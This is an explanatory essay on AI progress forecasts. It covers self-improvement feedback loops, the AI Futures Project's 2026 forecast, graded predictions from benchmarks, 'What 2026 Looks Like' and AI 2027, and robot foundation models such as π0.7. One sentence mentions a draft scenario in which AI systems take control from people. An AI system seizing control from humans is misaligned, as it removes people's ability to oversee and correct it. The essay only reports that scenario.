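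In response to the objection about chips, Kokotajlo and colleagues argued that smarter researchers can use computing power more efficiently. They attributed about half of AI progress since 2020 to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and computing power stopped growing, total progress would still be five times as fast. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a tenfold speed-up that critics doubt a company short of chips could achieve.

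Better evidence for their reply comes from TasteVal, in which Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power. Nobody knows whether the savings continue beyond the human level. The AI Futures Model extends a scale of human research taste well past the level of the best people, but nobody has ever seen how much the choice of experiments can improve beyond that level.

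### Naam's estimate of the loop

Naam allows that AI may one day improve itself without people, but he doubts that this would lead to an explosion. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If we measure the loop's strength as the ratio of λ to β, with chips fixed, his estimate implies a ratio between 0.1 and 0.2. With β = 1, each doubling of software would then take about 1.8 times as long as the one before.

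That is far below Forethought's median of 1.2. It is also below the 0.48 that results from combining this median with a = 0.4, so a shortage of chips alone would not explain Naam's pessimism. He also points to how little AI does alone. OpenAI's models completed only 86% of research tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, in the data he used from the first seven months of 2026. Anthropic's chart of how far AI had taken over its research showed no tasks that Claude completed autonomously. Naam expects AI to exceed people in fields where a computer can check every answer, such as formal mathematics, but sees no reason to assume the same in other fields.

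However, a loop measured in 2026 may get stronger as people do less of the work. Automating half of a researcher's work can at most double output, as in the earlier coding example, but automating 90% can raise it tenfold, and 99% a hundredfold. The last few tasks therefore matter more than all the earlier ones, and their effect would be hard to predict from past data. But research would still need chips, and the last tasks are probably the hardest to automate. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

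Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed the economics of self-sustaining acceleration in a July note for METR about a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough to produce it. METR's figures for Anthropic cannot show whether the feedback is that strong, because a company can double its pace with AI's help even when the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration. Progress that kept speeding up after the company stopped adding chips and staff would be evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, but AI companies have been adding both.

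### The forecast of 10 November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published the AI Futures Project's latest forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), five days after METR's assessment. They wanted to publish quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but they thought any errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

They first converted METR's estimate into a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7, which follows from a doubled pace with 80% of the increase credited to AI. Dividing the acceleration multiplicatively gives nearly the same result, since 2 to the power 0.8 is also about 1.7.

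To speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, AI would have to raise each worker's output by much more than that, almost fourfold if a = 0.4. But METR's team would not have been surprised by a total factor of 1.3 or 3, which correspond to AI speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.1. Someone who accepts the doubling but credits AI with only half of the acceleration gets an AI speed-up of about 1.3. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

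Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertain parameters |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI raises their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
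| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The straight-line method relies least on feedback, because it extends the recent pace of progress without further acceleration from automation. It still gives a date in 2027, because the recent pace is already well above the historical one. To reject that date, critics who doubt the feedback loop must also dispute the measurement of recent progress or the assumption that research taste will keep improving along with it.

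Research taste is the hardest part to check. According to iXBT, OpenAI's specialists said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still came mostly from people. Those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Researchers on the first and largest stage of training had developed some solutions together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging ideas but was not at all sure this would last.

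The method based on productivity reports depends on the informal polls that METR considered very weak evidence. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that the reports may be too optimistic, but thought an exponential curve might be too conservative. The method based on automation levels predicts when Claude will do work on its own, but the chart it uses shows no such work. Claude's share of work at lower levels has grown quickly, but that is only indirect evidence about the highest level.

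Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software-only singularity happens, so it isn't evidence that one will happen. If the chance of such a singularity within three years is 10–20%, as Erdil estimates, the model's date deserves correspondingly little weight.

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures with different parameters. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In the typical one, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later, because progress had been accelerating less steeply in the simulations that met both conditions.

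Few simulations passed even the first filter. Less than three months earlier, the group had used its most aggressive parameters, Kokotajlo's, and forecast a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi.

When a measurement is this surprising, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. Suppose there was a 4% chance beforehand that the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and that METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if it was and 15% of the time if it was not. METR's report should then raise the 4% to only about 14%. Keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 means assuming the measurement is certainly right. Lifland and colleagues had other reasons to distrust their model and looked for mistakes in it, but reached no firm conclusion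 about what had gone wrong. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data, and the straight-line extrapolation of research taste is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. If Anthropic's recent progress came partly from catching up with its rivals, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

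OpenAI's figures give some reason to suspect this. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI estimates that the field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, far less than double. But the forecast would come true if any one company automated its research, and Anthropic could do so even if OpenAI's progress remained steady.

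Similar reasoning can produce a much later date. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR built a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model, which predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. He built it before METR's work at Anthropic, so the new evidence would probably make his predicted date earlier. Mowshowitz agrees that 2027 is a serious possibility but warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date.

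All the group's forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues hope this assumption proves false, because they want AI companies to pause or slow down, ideally together and followed by an international agreement. The assumption does not cover accidental delays, so if chips ran short or training methods stopped working, and no superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2027, that would count against the forecast.

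## How have forecasts of AI progress since 2020 fared?

In 2021 and 2022, professional forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and exams. By 2025, they were overestimating progress on some benchmarks and underestimating it on others. Predictions about chip factories, propaganda and AI smarter than any human have more often been too early. Most of these forecasts came with dates and some with probabilities, so readers can score them more strictly than Simon's or Kurzweil's.

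### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each question. The two most closely watched benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

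The forecasters predicted that the best systems in June 2022 would score 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 68% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The forecasters had thought scores that high very unlikely, and had not expected 50% on MATH until 2025. They did better on the other two benchmarks, where AI improved somewhat faster than they expected at understanding video and somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to mislead it.

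Unlucky timing made the error on MATH look larger. Google announced the 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic if the deadline had been one day earlier. Timing does not explain the errors in longer forecasts. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%. Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, resolved at 94.8%.

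Some forecasters adjusted quickly. By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had published a year earlier, so he had been slightly too optimistic. He judged in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that the Metaculus community had done about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Their median forecast for MMLU had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give about 74%.

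The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the AI progress that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
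| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The errors on the three benchmark questions are smaller than the figures suggest. If the figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster would have given 50% on average, because results should land in the upper half of a forecast as often as in the lower half. The experts averaged 30% on these questions, which is a moderate error, and the superforecasters averaged 12%. The olympiad question had a yes-or-no answer, so the Brier score applies directly. AI systems achieved a gold-level result in July 2025, which gives the superforecasters a score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts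 gave this outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so it shifts the odds between the two groups towards the experts by that factor. The four questions together are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because all of them depended on the same improvement in language models.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Their accuracy had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks, so the tournament's results do not show which group's long-term forecasts deserve more trust.

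The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel predicted AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or more by 2030. The institute commented that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2030 outcome is not yet known, but if the institute is right, the panel is making the same error as in 2022.

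Forecasters can also overestimate AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a 2021 analysis that found weak evidence that Metaculus forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were roughly right on most benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the median forecast was 88% and the best score was 81%. Respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

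Some forecasts for 2026 have again underestimated AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of time horizons for the year already looked clearly too low by early March. The author had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. That prediction seemed to have failed too after AI systems proved dozens of specialised theorems, but on closer inspection the case was more ambiguous.

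### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo attempted something harder than forecasting one benchmark result at a time. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is a year-by-year story of AI development from 2022 to 2026. He gave no probabilities, and he wrote that he fully expected the world to diverge from the story quickly.

Astral Codex Ten later said "He got it all right", then listed several exceptions. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) was more careful, grading 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. With a small addition error corrected, 19 were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right and seven were wrong. The share of fully correct predictions fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition. Some predictions, such as "The hype is building",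 were also hard to get wrong.

Kokotajlo reviewed the whole essay in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with the journalist Clara Collier (Collier, 2026). The table combines the two reviews with later events.

| Year in the story | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right; ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 |
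| 2023 | Revenue is high enough to recover training costs within about a year | Right, according to both reviews |
| 2024 | No substantially bigger models | Disputed; the 2025 review counts it as a success, but Collier notes that companies did train some bigger ones |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips with export controls | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
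| 2024 | Excitement fades and chatbot use grows more slowly | Wrong |
| 2024 | AI-written propaganda is widespread and powerful | Mostly wrong, though hard to measure |
| 2024 | Kamala Harris wins the presidency | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Happened in 2022, with opponents who did not know they faced an AI |
| 2025 | Developers make models work longer before they answer, instead of making them bigger | Largely right |
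| 2025 | Safety researchers set traps for AI systems and argue over the confusing results | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do useful work across the economy | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Too low; Kokotajlo puts it in the billions |
| 2026 | Assistants play video games with their users as a main attraction | Wrong |
| 2026 | The internet splits into ideological territories with separate technology | Wrong |
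| 2026 | Chatbots develop a consistent way of talking about their own feelings | Partly right |

The essay's best predictions were about the technology itself. Kokotajlo expected companies to move from text predictors to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves while they reason, and then to agents that work together. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step would be at each stage, and that he had been lucky with the exact years. He wrongly expected developers to build agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web-research problems instead.

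Kokotajlo's forecasts were much less reliable on politics and manufacturing. According to the 2025 review, seven new chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, and none could make the most advanced chips. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical projects take. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had not predicted large numbers of robots and had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. But chatbots spread quickly because they run on phones and computers people already own, so their popularity is weak evidence of how fast companies can build factories.

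The published essay leaves out the most dramatic part of Kokotajlo's scenario. He later explained that his median date for advanced AI at the time was around 2029, and that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI systems take control from people. The successful predictions are therefore ones that many people who expected advanced AI much later could also have accepted. When Collier asked how far the essay's record should raise her confidence in *AI 2027*, he answered "not zero, but not infinite either", because the later scenario involves more technological changes.

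The essay also benefits from a selection effect. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop on such stories, and people remember his because much of it came true. If dozens of informed people had each written one, the best would look impressive even if nobody had much foresight. Luck alone is unlikely to explain so many correct details, but the essay would be more persuasive if someone had picked Kokotajlo out as a forecaster in advance.

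### *AI 2027* against events

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its timeline had matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

In early 2026 the group graded its own predictions for the previous year in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It compared how far each quantity had moved with how far the scenario had it moving, so that 100% would mean progress exactly on schedule. The overall result was about 65%. The table adds the scenario's values for 2026:

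| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months, by the group's estimate |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2026 | $55 billion | Probably over $65 billion by the end of July |
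| Leading company's valuation, 2026 | $2.5 trillion | About $1.4 trillion sought by OpenAI in September |
| 80% time horizon on coding, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | About three hours in May |
| AI's speed-up of software research, end of 2026 | 1.9 | Uncertain, possibly higher |

The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Faults in the benchmark may explain part of the shortfall. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The scenario also described many events in words, such as assistants that impressed people in advertisements but struggled to attract regular users. The group judged most of these predictions correct, but it was grading its own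 loosely worded claims, and it admitted that some had been easy to predict.

The 65% figure depends on how the group combined its predictions. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the group's graph is used. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the only version readers saw in April 2025, which contained an error, but 104% of the pace on a corrected version. Later in 2026 the group put overall progress at about 75% of the predicted pace.

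The scenario's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, runs from January to December 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals would stretch to 32 and 51 months, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. The group thought the 65% calculation was too simple because it expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly in later years. With an adjustment for that slowdown, its model projected a takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

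The scenario's forecasts for 2026 have had mixed results. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, well above the scenario's figure for the leading company. Valuations are below the forecast, judging by the $1.4 trillion that Bloomberg reported OpenAI was seeking. Time horizons are much further below it. In METR's latest results, the best models have a 50% time horizon of about one working week. If the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is the same as for Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is now about one working day, compared with about 15 working days in the scenario.

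Lifland and colleagues concluded in November that the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This seems to conflict with the table, since the scenario had a speed-up of 1.9 by the end of the year and METR's estimate implies only 1.7. The discrepancy probably arises because 1.9 refers to software research alone, while 1.7 covers all progress, including progress from extra chips. If software accounts for half of progress and AI does not affect the supply of chips, a software speed-up of 1.9 makes overall progress 1.45 times as fast. An overall speed-up of 1.7 would then require a software speed-up of about 2.4.

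The claim to be five months ahead depends almost entirely on METR's estimate for one company. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2 and software research by a factor of 1.4, which would put reality well behind the scenario. In early 2026 the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI had sped up research a year earlier. According to a reply published by Second Thoughts, that revision was the main reason this part of the scenario got such a low grade. Because the group has to re-estimate the speedup after the fact, it is a poor basis for precise claims about whether reality is ahead of the scenario.

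### Why the dates moved

News reports often said that the AI Futures Project's dates had moved from 2027 into the 2030s and back. Several of those reports mixed forecasts by different people and for different milestones, and in January 2026 the group published a post to correct "common misunderstandings" about how its forecasts had changed. The table lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians separately and names the milestone for each.

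| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | Later than 2027 |
| December 2025 to early 2026 | Automated coder | 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Only the two rows for the automated coder and the two for the superhuman AI researcher are directly comparable, and in both pairs the dates moved earlier. An indirect comparison is also possible, because an AI that can replace all of a company's researchers must be able to do its coding. Anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 must also expect an automated coder by then. On that reasoning, Lifland's date for an automated coder moved about five years earlier between December 2025 and November 2026, and Kokotajlo's moved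 about two years earlier.

Only Lifland's median was ever in the 2030s in these forecasts, so reports of a move from "2027" to "the 2030s" compare the scenario's year with one author's median. The group did acknowledge that its dates moved later during 2025. Its reasons included changes to its model and METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down.

The group's dates have moved earlier as well as later, but the size of the changes also matters. If a forecaster is well calibrated, half of the events that ever reach a probability of 50% should happen. Of 100 events that start at 10%, only ten should happen, so no more than 20 should ever reach 50%.

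In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027. His November forecast has no new figure for that date, but his probability could well be near 50%. A sound forecaster would make a change that large at most one time in five. That is unusual but not damning, and METR's report was major news. However, the group's own model had also given such a fast pace less than a 4% chance in November. Together, these figures suggest that the earlier forecasts put too little probability on early dates.

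The changes look more responsive than arbitrary, because the group published its reasons and the evidence did point in the direction it moved. But each new measurement moves the dates a lot, and the measurement behind the latest change is very uncertain. If Anthropic's promised analysis or METR's next assessment gives a much smaller speed-up, the dates will probably move later again. Someone who based a five-year plan on Lifland's December 2025 median would have had to start over within eleven months, so the full range of his forecast was more useful than its median.

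### Dated claims by company leaders

Company leaders usually give a date without a probability, or with a word such as "probably", and they seldom publish a test in advance.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei made one of the most specific forecasts. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He did not say whose code he meant. Across the software industry, AI was writing nowhere near 90% of code when the six months ended in September 2025. In October 2025 he said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the first deadline and two months after the date for "essentially all". The two claims may cover different code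 or different teams.

Amodei was still right about the direction, more so than many programmers believed at the time. Anthropic says AI's share of its code was in the low single digits before February 2025. A forecaster who expected AI to write 10% of the company's code in May 2026 would have been further off than Amodei was. His error was mostly in the timing, which was off by more than half a year at Anthropic and by longer elsewhere.

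In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that 2025 had brought agents that could do real cognitive work, that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. The claim about 2025 described a year that was already half over. The prediction for 2026 has come true in mathematics, at least on a modest reading. AI systems proved many new theorems that year, and in October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer could check, but the company warned that others could contain errors. Altman did not say how important an insight had to be or how much help people could give, so a sceptic could set a higher standard and consider the prediction unresolved. The prediction about robots is not due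 yet.

Elon Musk told the New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* grades that claim "mostly false", but adds that the uneven abilities of AI systems make it hard to judge. If "probably" meant 60%, his Brier score for that forecast is 0.36. In January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and would be by the end of 2027. His predicted date has moved from 2025 to 2026 or 2027, a smaller shift than in his forecasts for driverless cars.

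Other optimistic forecasts were easier to check and also proved wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* also records a 60% forecast by Aidan McLau that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, in 2025. None did. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that AGI would exist by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The review marked that as false too. The olympiad result that superforecasters had thought so unlikely came in the same year. Forecasters can underestimate AI on contest problems while overestimating it on Millennium problems because a contest problem has a known solution and takes hours, while an open Millennium problem has gone unsolved for decades.

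By its own definition, OpenAI met one of its targets on time. In October 2025 Altman announced a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 the company said it had done so. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

But OpenAI set the goal, chose the definition, took the measurements and announced the result, so the success is much weaker evidence than one judged by an outsider. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This does not contradict the claim, since a human intern also needs supervision, but it leaves unclear how OpenAI will decide whether it has met its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the company again chooses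 the test itself, outsiders will be able to check only whether it still employs people to do the research.

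## Why do some engineers expect capable robots soon?

Some engineers expect capable robots within a few years because they can now build robot software on top of AI models trained on internet text and images. Engineers used to program a robot separately for each job, but now they can adapt one large neural network to many jobs. In 2026, one such network did some tasks in rooms and on machines where it had not been trained to do them. Critics object that robots have far too little data to learn from, and almost none about touch. Optimists also have to explain how a robot will get through a long chore when small errors add up.

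### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from the internet to do things such as describe a picture, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. For its model π0.7, Physical Intelligence, a company founded in 2024 by former Google DeepMind researchers and academics, started from a version of Google's open Gemma model with four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). It added a smaller network of 860 million parameters, called an action expert, to produce the movements.

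The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with the positions of the robot's joints. It can also use up to six past frames from each camera, taken a second apart. A written prompt gives the task, such as "clean the kitchen", and the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door". A person or a second model can supply the subtasks. An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, to show details that are hard to put into words.

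The output is a batch of 50 movement commands, which covers one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a new batch based on fresh images, so it can correct its course two or three times a second.

Training adjusts the network to maximise the average, over all the recordings, of

log P(recorded movements | images, joint positions, prompt)

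which means making the recorded movements as probable as possible given what the robot's cameras showed. People do the same task in different ways, and this causes a problem. If half of them reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements hits the cup. The action expert therefore does not predict an average. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into one plausible movement, a method called flow matching.

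### Where the data come from

Teleoperation is the standard source of recordings. An operator guides the robot through a task, such as folding a towel, many times while a computer records the video and every joint position. The recordings are precise but slow to make, and the robot can learn only what the operator can do through the controls.

A simulator can produce recordings much more cheaply. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, discussed the limits of simulation in a 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. He wrote that simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can model accurately, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide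 whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

Videos of people at work are plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but flat video does not record exact finger positions in three dimensions, let alone forces. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at Berkeley, thinks video becomes more useful once a model has controlled a robot. In his interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he compared learning from video alone to watching sport for a year before finding out that you have to play tennis.

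Physical Intelligence also trains its model on recordings of its robots working alone, including their failures. Imitating failures would normally make a model worse, so Ai and colleagues label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a brisk pace. Some of the recordings come from specialist models trained on a single task by reinforcement learning, and the general model learns their skill by imitating them. The model did worse on every task in that comparison when the researchers left out either the labels or the robots' own recordings.

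### What the robots can do

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. They tested several kinds of novelty:

| Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Making espresso, folding laundry, building boxes | Nothing | About as good as specialist models trained for each task |
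| Following three to six instructions in a row in four kitchens and two bedrooms | The rooms | Much better than the company's two earlier models |
| Folding a T-shirt with a large two-armed industrial robot | Folding on this robot | 80% success |
| Scooping rice, wiping headphones, spinning a desk fan | No recordings collected for these tasks | Succeeded without further training |
| Loading an air fryer, toasting a bagel | No robot training episodes of these tasks | Succeeded with spoken-style, step-by-step instructions |

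The shirt result is the easiest to compare with human skill. Ten expert teleoperators, with an average of 375 hours of experience, tried to fold shirts through the same industrial robot for the first time and succeeded 80.6% of the time. On average they completed 90.9% of the task, compared with the model's 85.6%. The comparison favours the model, because someone folding a shirt by hand would almost never fail. But it suggests that an unfamiliar machine, as well as weak software, limits what robots can do.

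The air-fryer result is more disputed. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reported that the robots succeeded 5% of the time without instructions and 95% with human guidance. Ai and colleagues then used the human instructions to train a model that chooses subtasks, and the robot did five such tasks alone about as well as it had with a person's help. The researchers had found only two training episodes in which one of their robots closed an air fryer, plus some recordings from a public dataset. The Decoder examined the public recordings and reported in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* that one shows a robot arm opening an air-fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the test.

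The company calls those episodes "quite different" from its experiment, but admits that it is hard to be sure which tasks are new in such a large dataset. Whether a task is new matters a great deal for forecasts, because a model that needs a close match in its training data will need new recordings for nearly every chore.

Outsiders also lack an agreed test for comparing companies' claims. One candidate is the simulated benchmark RoboDojo-Sim. According to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), the Chinese company ManifoldAI took first place with a success rate of 36.05%, ahead of Nvidia and OpenAI. The article promotes the winner, and a simulator may be unfair to models trained on real robots. Even so, the top score is far below the rates Physical Intelligence reports on tasks it chose itself.

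In October 2026 Physical Intelligence let outside developers adapt its latest models to their own robots. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck on a commercial site with no operator inside the machine. Another customer spent four days adapting a model so that its two-armed robot could smooth the edges of metal parts. The company gave no success rate for either task, and its description of the wheel loader leaves open whether someone was supervising remotely.

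Revenue would be stronger evidence of a working product. Physical Intelligence had none yet in late October, according to Bloomberg sources cited in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). Skild AI, a rival maker of robot software, said in September that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million.

### Does more data reliably produce better robots?

If robots' performance improved predictably with more data, forecasters could estimate when robots would be good enough, much as they extrapolate time horizons for software. Ai and colleagues published a little evidence for this. They ranked their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on the full set, with and without quality labels. Performance sometimes declined as the dataset grew if the labels were left out, but it kept improving when they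 were included, even though the added recordings were worse.

This shows that the company can use imperfect data, which is much easier to collect. The experiment covers one task and roughly a threefold increase in data, so its results can't be extrapolated very far.

Another of their experiments suggests that variety matters more than quantity. They trained one model without a random fifth of the data and another without the fifth that had the greatest variety of tasks. The second model did much worse on new tasks, although both had the same amount of data. A company is therefore unlikely to teach its robots to load a dishwasher by recording the same towel-folding task another million times.

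### Levine's forecast

In September 2025 Patel asked Levine when a robot would be able to run a household on its own. Levine first said it would probably take less than ten years, then agreed when pressed that five years was a good median. That implies an even chance by about September 2030. He also hoped that within one or two years a robot would do something people wanted done, and do it well enough to be useful.

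The deadline for the shorter forecast falls between September 2026 and September 2027. The wheel loader in Utah could already count as a success, but Levine did not say how useful the robot had to be. When Patel suggested that robots would do most manual work by 2030, Levine declined to say what share they would do and said he expected people and robots to work together at first.

Levine reasons that a robot needs only one useful skill to start. Once customers use it, it collects data from real work, the data make it better, and customers give it more to do. Engineers call this a data flywheel. A robot might start by making coffee and eventually run the coffee shop. Levine compares this progression to that of coding assistants, which began by completing single functions and later took on larger pieces of work.

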